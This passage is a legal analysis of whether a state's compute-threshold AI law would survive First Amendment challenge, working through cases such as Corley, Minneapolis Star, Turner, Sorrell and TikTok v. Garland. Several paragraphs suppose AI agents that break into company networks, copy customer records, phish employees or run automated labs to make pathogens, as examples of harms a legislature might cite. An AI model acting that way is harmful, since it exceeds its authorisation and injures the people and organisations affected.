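The best precedent for a state is probably *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for the film studios. The studios encrypted the films on their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, after which anyone could copy a film and send it around the world. Eric Corley posted DeCSS on the website of his magazine for hackers, and the studios sued under a federal copyright law that bans distributing such tools.

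Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the idea that code is exempt from regulation because it is speech. In the trial court's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Code As Speech*, he wrote that code is no more purely expressive than an assassination is purely a political statement. The appeals court accepted that programs are speech when they convey information to people, as recipes and musical scores do, but it said that DeCSS also had a function. A person has to understand a recipe and decide to use it before it has any effect, whereas a computer can run DeCSS for someone who has never read its code.

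Corley's lawyers argued that the law was content-based because it targeted expression on one topic, how to get around DVD encryption. The Second Circuit replied that the law applied to DeCSS "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer", and that the government had no interest in what a person might learn by reading the program. The judges compared the law to a ban on trafficking in skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS.

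The order also barred Corley from knowingly linking to other sites that offered the program. This was harder to justify, because a link gives the reader an address. Corley's side compared it to a newspaper printing the addresses of bookstores that sell obscene books. The court answered that a link also takes the reader to the program with one click, and that copies could spread worldwide before anyone could stop them. The court again relied on what the link did, but the link did less than the program, and information was a larger part of what the order restricted.

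*Corley* came 14 years before *Reed* and binds only the federal courts in the Second Circuit's three states. New York is one of them, so *Corley* could matter directly in a challenge to that state's frontier AI law. The reasoning in *Corley* also fits *Reed*'s second step fairly well, since the judges looked at how the government justified the law at issue there.

### Readers and agents

Suppose a user asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus, reads the answer and follows it. The harm depends on the user understanding the answer, and it wouldn't have happened if the model had answered in a language the user couldn't read or translate. If a state gave this danger as its reason for a compute threshold, *Boos*, *Eichman* and *McCullen* would all favor the developer.

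Suppose an AI agent, a model that operates software on its own, finds an unprotected server on a company's network and copies the customer records. The agent may write thousands of words along the way, including commands and notes to itself, but nobody has to read them. They work as DeCSS did, by making computers do things. A state can describe this harm in the same terms as a burglary, and a court that followed *Corley* would probably accept preventing it as a content-neutral reason for regulation.

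It would be a mistake to conclude that biological risks are always communicative and cyber risks never are. If an agent ordered genetic material and ran the equipment in an automated laboratory, it could make a pathogen without teaching anyone biology. An agent could also get into a network by emailing an employee, posing as the IT department and asking for a password. That attack works only because the employee reads the email and believes it. (The state would have a different answer in this case, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.)

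A harder case is a model that explains an exploit, a way of using a flaw in software to break into a system. If the model describes the flaw in English and a person uses the description to write an attack program, the harm depends on that person understanding the description. But if the model supplies a finished program that the person runs without reading, the case is close to *Corley*. Models' answers often contain both an explanation and a program. A judge might then ask which part worried the state, and the state could reasonably say it was only the program. That argument is less convincing if an attacker would need the explanation to adapt the program to a particular target.

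Agents make even this distinction harder to maintain. A person could paste the English description into another model and tell it to carry out the attack, without understanding the description. The description would then work nearly as well as a program. The Second Circuit treated recipes differently from code because a recipe needed a human cook, which was a safe assumption in 2001. A court could extend *Corley* to any text that a machine can act on, but that would soon include most technical writing. If it instead limited *Corley* to conventional programs, the law would classify the danger of a program and an English description differently even when both made the same break-in equally easy.

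### Volokh's objection and the best reply

Eugene Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) makes the main argument against treating such laws as neutral. It discusses speech that makes it easier for people to commit crimes or do other harm, such as a textbook that describes how to make bombs or an article about security flaws in an operating system. Volokh says that restrictions on this speech are content-based and that intermediate scrutiny would be the wrong test for them. He sets aside source code, which a computer can run without anyone reading it. But he says his analysis would still cover descriptions in ordinary language, since these are dangerous "precisely because they communicate to humans".

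Volokh gives the full argument in a companion article, excerpted in his blog series *It's Conduct, Not Speech*. He classifies a law by what triggers it when the government applies it to speech. A 90-decibel limit applies to a protester's bullhorn because of its volume, while a law against aiding and abetting crime applies to a burglary manual because of what the manual says. The second law is therefore content-based as applied, even if its text never mentions speech and legislators were thinking only of conduct such as driving a getaway car. Volokh warns that if such laws escaped serious review, the government could use a ban on aiding the enemy to punish people whose speeches helped an antiwar candidate win an election.

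This argument doesn't depend on bad motives. Volokh accepts that the government's motive in such cases "may well be quite pure", and he presents his view as a reason to doubt theories like Kagan's that focus on motive. The Supreme Court later adopted much of his reasoning. On the day of the *Humanitarian Law Project* decision, Volokh wrote in *Freedom of Speech and Generally Applicable Statutes* (2010) that the Justices were quite right to reject the government's claim that a general law about conduct needs only intermediate scrutiny.

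Volokh would still deny protection to speech addressed to people whom the speaker knows to be criminals, and to information with almost no lawful use. He would also make an exception for extraordinarily severe harm, on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague. He doesn't think strict scrutiny gives a clear answer for information that has both good and bad uses. The Supreme Court once refused to let cities ban leaflets just because some readers would drop them on the street. But in another case it upheld a ban on all campaigning near polling places, because officials couldn't easily separate the intimidating speech from the rest. Most people who ask a model about viruses have innocent reasons, so a court that followed the leaflet case would probably protect the model's answers, while one that followed the polling place case might not.

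The best reply to Volokh is that the state is regulating a capability, whether or not it comes in the form of words. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs materials, equipment and skill. A model that coaches them through repeated failed experiments supplies the skill, much as a hired technician would. Judge Kaplan's discussion of causation in the DeCSS case gives this reply some support. He conceded that function is only "a proxy for effects or harm" and that the program did nothing until somebody chose to run it. He treated the question of how close the connection between speech and harm must be as a practical judgment. A judge who accepts that one human decision doesn't break that connection for a program might also find that several more don't break it for very good instructions.

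The philosopher Thomas Scanlon's theory of free speech might help the state a little. Scanlon argued that a government may not restrict speech on the ground that it persuades people. His argument doesn't cover facts that merely give people the means to do what they already wanted to do, such as pathogen instructions. But Volokh points out that this gap gives little reason to restrict such facts, because Scanlon never claimed his was the only reason to protect speech.

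The capability argument probably fails as a defense of a law against particular answers. *Humanitarian Law Project* directly contradicts it, because passing on a skill triggered the law in that case. *Corley* doesn't support it either, because the judges there distinguished code from recipes. Some lower courts have been more receptive. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, reasoning that the First Amendment doesn't always block a general law against aiding crime. But that decision came before the Supreme Court decided *Humanitarian Law Project*.

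The argument works better for a compute threshold. A publisher can avoid liability for aiding burglary by printing a different book, but a developer can't get below $10^{26}$ FLOP by training its model to say different things. So a threshold is not content-based as applied in Volokh's strict sense. The developer would have to rely on his broader claim that a law is content-based if it restricts speech because the speech's content may cause harm. That claim is very close to *Reed*'s second step, and it makes the outcome depend on which harms the legislature had in mind. If the legislature was worried about agents that break into networks by themselves, the state could accept Volokh's whole argument and still call its reason neutral.

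## Newspaper taxes with size cutoffs

A state with a neutral reason for its compute threshold could still lose if the threshold singles out a few speakers. The Supreme Court has twice struck down taxes that fell only on a state's largest newspapers. In the second case, the Court found no sign that legislators objected to anything the papers had printed, so a developer could cite that case without relying on *Reed*'s second step.

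### Louisiana's two percent

In July 1934 Louisiana imposed a tax of 2 percent on the advertising receipts of any publication with a circulation above 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen newspapers, owned by nine publishers, owed the tax. It did not apply to 120 weeklies or to four competing dailies with circulations slightly below the cutoff. A paper whose circulation rose from 20,000 to 20,001 would go from owing nothing to owing 2 percent of all its advertising receipts.

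Twelve of the thirteen papers criticized Huey Long, the senator who dominated the state's politics, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Grosjean v. American Press Co., Inc*. In a circular to every state legislator, Long and the governor complained of "lying newspapers" and called the measure "a tax on lying".

In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held the tax unconstitutional. Justice George Sutherland's opinion doesn't mention Long or the circular, and much of it is about English history. Parliament began taxing newspapers and advertisements in 1712, mainly to suppress criticism of the Crown, and opponents called these duties "taxes on knowledge". Massachusetts tried similar taxes in the 1780s and soon repealed them. Sutherland concluded that the framers of the First Amendment had meant to rule out such taxes. He called Louisiana's tax a "deliberate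 and calculated device" for limiting the circulation of information. He found its form suspicious because liability depended on how many copies a paper circulated, not on how much advertising it carried.

Sutherland attributed a bad purpose to the legislature, but he inferred it from the history and design of the tax, not from legislators' statements. The publishers had stressed the political background in their brief and at oral argument, so the Justices knew about it. Later opinions disagree about how much the legislature's purpose mattered. In 1968 the Court said it had been irrelevant, while opinions in 1973 and 1978 suggested the opposite.

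### Minnesota's ink and paper

Nobody produced a similar circular in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota exempted newspapers from its general sales tax. In 1971 the legislature began taxing the ink and paper used in publications, although it didn't tax the components of any other goods made for retail sale. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth of ink and paper that each publication used in a year. At a tax rate of 4 percent, the exemption saved each publication up to $4,000 a year.

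Most newspapers then owed nothing. In 1974, only 11 publishers paid the tax, on 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation papers. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, or about 68 percent. In 1975, 13 publishers paid, on 16 of 374 papers, and the company's share was again about two-thirds. In each year, three publishers owed less than $1,000, and only two, including the Star and Tribune Company, owed more than $100,000.

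The company sued for a refund and won. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, found no evidence of a censorial motive apart from the structure of the tax. There were few other sources of evidence, because the legislature recorded only some of its proceedings and its rules barred using the recordings as evidence of intent. O'Connor wrote that the Court did not "impugn the motives" of the legislators, and that a law can violate the First Amendment without illicit intent.

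O'Connor's main argument was that a legislature would meet political opposition from every business if it tried to impose a crushing tax on all of them. If it can tax the press alone, most of that opposition disappears, and the threat of a higher tax may discourage newspapers from criticizing the government. She therefore required Minnesota to show a compelling interest that it could not achieve without treating the press differently. Raising revenue didn't qualify, since the state could have taxed businesses generally.

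The $100,000 exemption was a separate defect. Minnesota argued that it was fairer to put the burden on large publications, which could better afford it and imposed more social costs. O'Connor doubted this because the state offered no similar exemption to small businesses outside the press. She thought a tax that falls on so few papers begins to look like a penalty on the largest ones.

In dissent, Justice William Rehnquist estimated that the ordinary sales tax, which the majority agreed the state could have imposed, would have cost the company $3,685,092 over the two years. The ink and paper tax had cost it $1,244,747, about a third as much. He did not see how a law that saved a newspaper money abridged its freedom. O'Connor replied that a state with the power to treat the press separately could later use that power to impose heavier burdens. She also said that judges are bad at comparing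 the burdens of different taxes.

Justice Byron White agreed with Rehnquist that the tax had probably helped the company, but he voted to strike it down solely because the exemption left so few papers paying. Eight of the nine Justices therefore objected to the size cutoff, one more than objected to a special tax on the press. The size cutoff is also the feature of the tax that most resembles a compute threshold.

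O'Connor never called the tax content-based, but she said that special treatment of the press, unless justified by some "special characteristic" of the press, suggests a wish to suppress expression. Her reasoning fits Kagan's "motive-hunting" theory fairly well.

### When a state may treat media differently

If every difference in treatment were suspect, legislatures could hardly write a tax code. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, an Arkansas sales tax that covered cable television but not newspapers or magazines. For about two years it didn't cover satellite television either. O'Connor wrote this opinion too, and listed three features that make a tax on speakers suspect:

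- It singles out the press.
- It targets a small group of speakers.
- It depends on the content of what they say.

Arkansas's tax had none of these features. It applied to goods in general and to services such as electricity and hotel rooms, and it covered about 100 cable systems with a wide variety of programs. O'Connor contrasted it with an earlier version of the state's sales tax, which the Court had struck down in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987). That version exempted religious, professional, trade and sports magazines, so at most three magazines in the state paid it.

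She explained that a burden on only a few speakers may affect only a limited range of views and so distort public debate much as a content-based law would. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, asked how many speakers, between three and one hundred, a tax must reach before the danger ends, and the majority gave no number. He also pointed out that most towns had only one cable operator, so locally the tax could fall on a single speaker.

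*Leathers* also relied on two 1946 cases, *Mabee v. White Plains Publishing* and *Oklahoma Press v. Walling*, that may help a state more than the tax cases do, because they show that a size cutoff among newspapers can sometimes survive a First Amendment challenge. The federal law on minimum wages and overtime exempted certain small newspapers, and publishers of larger dailies complained that this discriminated against them. The Court upheld the exemption because it saw no attempt to penalize the larger papers and the law applied to many other kinds of businesses.

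### Compute compared with ink

Corbin Barthold compares an AI law to a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which is almost exactly what Minnesota imposed. A newspaper needs ink, and an AI developer needs compute, before either can put anything in front of a reader. How much they use doesn't show what the content is about, and a high enough cutoff applies only to the biggest users. Few companies can afford a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The number of developers above such a threshold is probably closer to the 11 publishers in Minnesota than to the 100 cable systems in Arkansas, though it should rise as computing gets cheaper.

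In *Minneapolis Star*, Justice O'Connor accepted that newspapers must pay general taxes and obey general economic rules, including antitrust and labor laws. A state could presumably tax ink if it taxed other manufacturers' supplies in the same way, and it could apply a general electricity tax to a data center that trains language models.

The Louisiana comparison is weaker in one respect, because circulation measures how many people a paper reaches, while training compute doesn't measure a model's audience. A model above the threshold might have no users, and one below it might have millions. The user cutoff in Florida's social media law is closer to Louisiana's. Sutherland objected to a tax that gave publishers a reason to reach fewer people. A developer could similarly avoid a compute threshold by stopping just short of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the pressure would be to limit the model's quality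 instead of the size of its readership.

Under O'Connor's opinion, a material's nonexpressive uses help a state's case only if the law reaches them. Ink has such uses, including printing cereal boxes, but Minnesota taxed only ink used in publications. A state could argue that compute has many nonexpressive uses, such as training models that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins. A threshold that covers every kind of model has a better claim to be general than one that covers only language models. That claim would be weak, however, if nearly all the models above the line were language models.

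The U.S. Supreme Court hasn't settled how to treat a law of that kind. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law requiring TikTok to break with its Chinese owner or stop operating in the United States. In an unsigned opinion, the Court conceded that it had no "clear framework" for rules on non-expressive activity that fall disproportionately on speakers, and it simply assumed that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought precedent, including *Minneapolis Star*, left no doubt that it did.

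The state could also argue that a duty to report safety incidents isn't a tax. O'Connor reasoned in part that Minnesota could have raised the same money from other businesses, but other businesses can't supply safety reports on a developer's language model. The wage cases also help the state, because they upheld a size cutoff in a regulation that wasn't a tax. However, that cutoff exempted some small papers from a general law, and a frontier AI law usually isn't part of a general law.

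O'Connor's argument about politics applies to reporting duties almost as well as to taxes. A legislature that can impose duties on a handful of developers can add to them without annoying anyone else, and a developer that expects more duties next year may want to stay on good terms with the government. Calling the law a regulation could even weaken the state's case, since *Leathers* relied partly on the especially broad freedom legislatures have in designing taxes. Louisiana's law required sworn reports every three months, with up to six months in prison for failing to file. But the publishers sued over the section that imposed the tax, and Sutherland didn't consider whether the reports would have been valid alone, so the case doesn't settle the matter.

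The most important difference is that a compute threshold may track risk. Nobody suggested that newspapers above Minnesota's $100,000 cutoff were more dangerous than those below it. If larger models are more dangerous, size could be the "special characteristic" that justifies different treatment, which Minnesota lacked. *TikTok* is the best evidence for this argument. The Court applied only intermediate scrutiny even though the law named a single company. It held that TikTok's scale and a foreign adversary's ability to collect data on 170 million Americans justified the special treatment. The Justices stressed that the holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

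The characteristic that justified the law in *TikTok* was unrelated to what anyone said in a video. A state might defend a compute threshold by saying that the largest models can explain how to make a pathogen. That is a good reason for singling out those models, but it refers to content. The Court repeated in *TikTok* that strict scrutiny applies when a legislature's choice among speakers reflects a preference about content. The developer would say that the threshold reflects such a preference, and the state would answer that fear of a weapon is not a preference about speech.

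A legislature worried only about the electric grid would have the reverse problem. Its reason is neutral under *Reed*, but aluminum smelters and other data centers also use a great deal of power, so a developer could ask why the law applies only to AI training. O'Connor asked Minnesota a similar question. The state could cite another passage from *TikTok*, which says that a government need not address every part of a problem at once. That reply would be more convincing if the legislature had at least considered other large power users.

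The state's best answer to both objections is probably the danger that AI agents will break into computer networks on their own. That danger doesn't depend on anyone reading what the agent writes, and smelters don't pose it. The state would still have to show that the danger rises with training compute. Otherwise the threshold would look like Minnesota's exemption, a cutoff that happened to leave a few large companies paying the tax.

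## Which parts of a legislative record count: O'Brien, Turner and Sorrell

A judge who wants to know why a legislature adopted a compute threshold has to work from the legislative record. Dozens or hundreds of people voted for the law, most without saying anything about it, and they may have had different reasons. The record includes the findings and definitions enacted in the law itself, along with the committee reports, hearings and speeches that accompanied it.

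### The draft card case

On March 31, 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft cards on the steps of the South Boston courthouse. Federal law already punished anyone who forged or altered a draft card when Congress amended it in 1965 to cover anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" one. O'Brien argued that Congress had passed the amendment to silence protesters like him.

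The appeals court largely agreed. Men already had to carry their cards at all times, so in its view the new ban served no purpose unless Congress was targeting people who burned cards in public. Chief Justice Earl Warren rejected this reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The ban applied equally to a man who destroyed his card in private. The cards also remained useful after they arrived in the mail, for instance as proof of registration and a reminder to report a change of address.

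Warren then refused to consider whether Congress had a bad motive. He called it a familiar principle that courts don't strike down an otherwise constitutional law for that reason, and he thought judges would often guess motives wrong. One legislator's reason for giving a speech "is not necessarily what motivates scores of others" to vote for the bill. Courts consult such speeches to interpret an unclear law, but Warren thought striking one down was much more serious. Striking it down would also accomplish little, because Congress could pass an identical law after somebody made a "wiser" speech about it.

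If a court applied strict scrutiny to a state's compute threshold because the sponsor had talked about pathogens, legislators could likewise re-enact the threshold the next year and talk about electricity instead.

Warren allowed a few exceptions where courts may ask about purpose, such as when they have to decide whether a law is a punishment. He explained *Grosjean* by saying that Louisiana's newspaper tax was invalid because of its inevitable effect, whatever the legislature's purpose.

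In O'Brien's case, only one senator and two members of the House had spoken about the substance of the ban, which the House passed by 393 votes to 1. Warren said that if purpose did matter, the Court would also have to consider the "more authoritative" reports of the two armed services committees, which he reprinted in an appendix. The Senate committee complained of "defiant" destruction by "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy", and the House committee complained of people who openly defied their government. Both committees also said the burnings threatened the country or its ability to raise an army. Warren took this to mean that they were worried about the smooth running of the draft.

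That reading was generous, because a judge applying the disagreement half of *Reed*'s second step could easily treat the phrase "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy" as evidence of hostility to a message.

*O'Brien* is also less useful to a state than it first appears. Warren wouldn't examine legislators' motives, but he required the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing expression. He distinguished O'Brien's case from one in which that interest arises "in some measure" because the government thinks the communication itself is harmful. A state that defends a compute threshold by pointing to pathogen instructions has told the court that its interest is of this kind, so the developer can prove it without quoting any legislator. Warren was also deciding whether to void a law, while *Reed*'s second step only determines how strictly a court reviews one.

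### Findings that praised local news

The government's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994). In 1992 Congress required cable systems to set aside a little over a third of their channels for local commercial and public broadcast stations. It feared that cable companies would otherwise drop the stations, which would then lose viewers and advertising, and that the 40 percent of Americans without cable might lose free television as a result. Cable operators and programmers challenged these "must-carry" rules.

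Congress wrote unusually detailed findings into the statute, and several referred to what broadcasters put on the air. These gave challengers strong support for arguing that the law was content-based. Congress praised public television for "educational and informational programming" and local stations for news and public affairs programs "critical to an informed electorate". It also claimed a substantial interest in promoting "a diversity of views".

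Five Justices held that it was content-neutral anyway. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the *Turner* opinion, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices Harry Blackmun, John Paul Stevens and David Souter joined him on this point. Kennedy reasoned that the text favored stations because of how they transmitted their programs, not because of the programs' content. He accepted that a facially neutral law can still be content-based if its "manifest purpose" is to regulate speech because of its message. But he concluded that Congress's overriding objective was to preserve free television, and that the design and operation of the rules confirmed this.

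Kennedy took the praise for local programming to mean only that broadcast television had some value and was worth saving, not that Congress thought it was worth more than cable. He added that the government had very little influence over what broadcasters showed, so must-carry would have been a poor way to control what cable subscribers watched. He also repeated Warren's rule against striking down laws because of legislators' motives.

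Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, and three other Justices joined this part of her opinion. She pointed out that Congress rarely puts its reasons in the body of a statute, and thought that when it does, a court can fairly assume those are the reasons. In her view, the findings most naturally explained Congress's controversial choice to prefer broadcasters to cable programmers, since Congress did not need long findings to establish that broadcast television has some value.

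O'Connor found further evidence in the operative provisions, the parts of a law that set its requirements. When the Federal Communications Commission decided whether a station qualified for must-carry in a particular market, it had to consider whether other stations already covered the news that mattered there. A low-power station qualified only if it would meet local needs for news and information that full-power stations weren't meeting. She conceded that Congress might have had entirely benign motives, but a preference for local news still refers to content, even without hostility to other programs.

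O'Connor said a court could not ignore a content-based justification on the face of a statute just because the statute also contained a neutral one. She did not think evidence that some legislators voted for a law for content-based reasons was enough to make the law content-based, and neither was the mere possibility of such a reason.

O'Connor's reading of the findings was probably more natural, but Kennedy's got five votes. A state can therefore cite *Turner* to argue that a legislature may discuss content in its findings without making the law content-based, as long as a neutral objective explains what the law does. This would help a legislature that wrote several pages about AI agents breaking into networks and one sentence about models that can provide chemistry information.

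The argument is weaker for a legislature that was concerned only about dangerous knowledge. The must-carry rules would still have made sense as a rescue of struggling broadcasters if Congress had deleted every reference to local news and education, but a state's findings might not explain the threshold at all without their references to dangerous knowledge. Congress had also praised the programs it mentioned, whereas a legislature that says models can explain how to grow a virus is identifying the explanation as the problem.

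### Vermont's drug marketing law

Developers would rather cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Pharmacies know which doctors prescribe which drugs, and many sell this information to firms that analyze it for drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' salespeople, called detailers, use it to decide which doctors to visit and what to say to them. In 2007 Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling or disclosing the information for marketing, and manufacturers from using it for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers and several other kinds of users could still get it.

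Vermont's legislature found that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines was often one-sided, because makers of brand-name drugs spent so much on promotion. It also found that detailing left doctors with "incomplete and biased information".

Kennedy also wrote this majority opinion, for six Justices, and held that the law was content-based. He again started with the text, which this time was enough to show that. The law singled out marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and it singled out drug manufacturers as speakers. He then turned to the findings, which he said dispelled "any doubt".

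The Court didn't need the legislature's findings to call the law content-based. It did need evidence beyond the text to support its more serious charge that Vermont was discriminating against a viewpoint, because the law covered the marketing of all prescription drugs, both brand-name and generic. To show that the law targeted one side, Kennedy relied on the legislature's complaints about brand-name companies and the trial court's finding that detailers promote only branded drugs. This evidence may not have affected the outcome, because he concluded that the law would also fail the more lenient test for commercial speech.

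That makes the holding an imperfect precedent against a compute threshold, which has no equivalent of the word "marketing". A hypothetical in the same opinion is a closer match. Kennedy imagined a government that wanted to frustrate an upcoming demonstration and so required two years' notice for parade permits. He wrote that the law would look neutral, but "its purpose to suppress speech and its unjustified burdens on expression" would make it unconstitutional.

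A developer can quote this as the Court's own example of a neutrally worded law that is unconstitutional because of its purpose. The state can answer that Kennedy mentioned unjustified burdens as well as purpose, and that there is no honest reason to require two years' notice of a parade. A duty to report safety incidents is much less suspicious. The example also doesn't show how a court would discover the purpose if the burden didn't reveal it.

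Kennedy did address that elsewhere in the opinion, though he used precedent oddly. He quoted Warren's statement in *O'Brien* that a law's "inevitable effect" may make it unconstitutional, and added that "a statute's stated purposes may also be considered". But Warren had brought up effect to explain why purpose was irrelevant. The two opinions are easier to reconcile if the emphasis is on "stated". Warren objected to guessing at purpose from three speeches, and a judge doesn't have to guess at reasons that the legislature has enacted.

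It is hard to say whether a compute threshold is more like the rules in *Turner* or the law in *Sorrell*. In both cases Kennedy read the legislature's findings in light of the law's text. He read them charitably when the text was neutral, and as confirmation that the law was content-based when the text drew a line based on content. A compute threshold has neutral text, so its findings should get the charitable reading. But Vermont's legislature objected to what an audience would hear, which Congress in 1992 mostly did not. A legislature that enacts a finding about pathogen instructions is closer to Vermont's in that respect, although it objects to accurate instructions and Vermont's objected to a sales pitch.

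### Emails and private motives

A developer might suspect that a legislature's official reason for a law is not the real one. If the findings mention only the electric grid but everyone at the hearings talked about bioweapons, the developer will want to see the sponsor's emails. In Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the Eleventh Circuit's *In re Hubbard* (2015) will probably prevent it from getting them.

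In the November 2010 election, Republicans won both houses of Alabama's legislature for the first time since Reconstruction. In a special session the next month, the legislature stopped public employees from using payroll deductions to pay dues to any organization that spent part of the money on politics. The state's main teachers' union said the law was revenge for its opposition to Republican education policies. The union subpoenaed the governor, his predecessor and the leaders of both houses for drafts of the law and related emails, along with any documents from 2009 or 2010 about the union.

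The trial judge ordered them to comply, and the appeals court reversed. Chief Judge Ed Carnes relied first on legislative privilege, which protects lawmakers from having to explain or document their motives in most private lawsuits. It also covers governors when they propose or sign legislation. Courts can set the privilege aside for an important federal interest, such as a criminal prosecution, but Carnes found no such interest here because he thought the union had no valid claim. Citing *O'Brien*, he held that nobody can challenge a "facially constitutional" law on free speech grounds by claiming that lawmakers had an impermissible purpose. The Fourth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits had already rejected similar claims by unions, and the Tenth had rejected one by a Planned Parenthood chapter.

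Carnes had to distinguish an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision in favor of a union in Gwinnett County, Georgia. A school board there had ended payroll deductions only for that union's members, and board members admitted doing so because of the union's activities. Carnes said that *O'Brien* didn't apply when a policy explicitly singled out a particular group. A compute threshold doesn't explicitly single out any company, even if every legislator could list the companies it would cover.

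*Hubbard* may be narrower than it sounds, however. A state has no duty to collect a union's dues, and the court had already held that Alabama's law "only declines to promote speech, rather than abridging it". A law that delays or restricts the release of a model, by contrast, might well burden speech. Carnes also didn't discuss *Reed*, which the Supreme Court had decided four months earlier. He had no need to, because the union was claiming retaliation and wasn't asking the court to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

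The Eleventh Circuit made that extension in *NetChoice v. Attorney General of Florida* (2022). Florida had restricted how social media companies could moderate posts, but only if a company had more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users. The companies argued that the size cutoffs hid a viewpoint-based motive to punish large platforms for a supposed bias against conservatives. They had plenty of evidence, including Governor Ron DeSantis's accusation when he signed the law that they favored "the dominant Silicon Valley ideology". In the enacted findings, the legislature accused platforms of unfairly censoring Floridians but did not mention a political side.

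Judge Kevin Newsom didn't doubt that a perception of left-wing bias had driven the law, and elsewhere in his opinion he cited that perception as a sign that content moderation conveys a message. But he relied on *Hubbard* to reject the argument that this motive subjected the whole law to strict scrutiny. The companies still won on most of the law because he thought most of its restrictions on moderation would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

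This precedent would hurt a developer challenging a compute threshold if it were still in force. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), however, the Supreme Court vacated the judgment because neither the Eleventh Circuit nor the Fifth, which had upheld a similar Texas law, had properly considered every application of the laws. *Hubbard* itself remains good law, but the decision that applied it to a size cutoff in a law burdening speech is no longer binding. Judges in the Eleventh Circuit may still find that decision persuasive.

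Developers can also cite *Moody*. Justice Elena Kagan, in a part of her opinion that four other Justices joined, rejected Texas's interest in correcting the mix of views on social media because it was related to suppressing expression. She took that interest mainly from the state's briefs, then added that the law's main sponsor and the governor had said much the same thing, more colorfully. Justice Samuel Alito regarded this discussion as nonbinding. Even if he was right, five Justices were willing to consider a signing statement and a sponsor's remarks, at least as confirmation of what the state had already told the courts.

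The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, seems more willing than the Eleventh to consider purpose. In *Valle Del Sol v. Whiting* (2013), Arizona defended its limits on hiring day laborers from the roadside as a traffic safety measure. The judges were skeptical, partly because the limits were part of an immigration law whose enacted statement of purpose didn't mention traffic. In *Arizona Students' Association v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2016), the same court let a student group sue the board for ending collection of the group's fees, allegedly because the group had supported a ballot measure. The facts are a lot like *Hubbard*'s, but the defendant was a university board rather than a legislature, so the two decisions probably don't conflict. Neither Ninth Circuit case involved a facially neutral statute that a court called content-based because of its sponsors' statements.

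### Ranking the evidence

No court has set out an order of importance for all this material. For a facially neutral law such as a compute threshold, the cases suggest roughly the following, from most weight to least:

1. **Operative definitions and duties.** Kennedy started with the text in both of his opinions, and in *Turner* he used the design of the rules to check what Congress said about its purpose. If a threshold law also defines a reportable incident as a model explaining how to make a weapon, a developer can use the definition as evidence of why the threshold is there. It may not need *Reed*'s second step at all to attack the reporting duty, since that duty refers to content in its text.
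2. **Enacted findings.** The legislature voted on them, so they avoid most of Warren's worry about guesswork. O'Connor would have treated them as close to conclusive. The *Turner* majority was willing to read around them when the text was neutral and another objective explained the law.
3. **Committee reports.** Warren considered them more authoritative than speeches, though he discussed them only in case purpose mattered. Many state legislatures publish staff analyses instead, and these probably deserve somewhat less weight if no committee has adopted them.
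4. **Sponsors' remarks.** These are the evidence that Warren refused to use, and O'Connor agreed that some legislators' reasons don't make a law content-based. A sponsor's remarks can still support a reading that the statute or the state's briefs already suggest, as they did in *Moody*.
5. **Signing statements.** A governor takes part in making the law but usually speaks after the legislature has voted, so no legislator can have relied on what the governor said. Kagan cited the Texas governor's remarks alongside the sponsor's, so the gap between the two is small.
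6. **Later briefs.** A lawyer who writes a brief years afterward is poor evidence of what legislators were thinking. In *Sorrell*, Vermont offered a new reading of its own statute for the first time at oral argument, and Kennedy called the change "particularly troubling" in a First Amendment case.

Ranking briefs last is misleading when a brief hurts the government that filed it. The Court used St. Paul's brief against the city in *R.A.V.* and Texas's briefs against the state in *Moody*. Similarly, by the time *Turner* returned to the Supreme Court in 1997, the government was defending must-carry partly as a way to preserve diverse, high-quality programming. O'Connor, dissenting again, said this strongly reinforced her view that the rules were content-based, but the majority upheld them under intermediate scrutiny.

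Briefs would be the most important source if "justified" in *Ward* and *Reed* refers to the interest that the government asserts in court. A state's lawyers would then have to decide whether to cite the prevention of an engineered pandemic. It is probably the most compelling interest they could offer under strict scrutiny, but citing it might persuade the court to apply strict scrutiny in the first place.

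## TikTok v. Garland: a content-based reason beside a neutral one

A state that cites an engineered pandemic as a reason for its law may still avoid strict scrutiny if it also has a neutral reason. A law has a mixed justification when some of the reasons for it refer to content and others don't. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a law in *TikTok v. Garland* and upheld it on its neutral reason alone.

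### How Congress came to name one app

TikTok's algorithm picks short videos for each user based on what that user has watched and liked. The American company that runs TikTok belongs to ByteDance, which has operations in China and is subject to Chinese laws that require it to help with the government's intelligence work.

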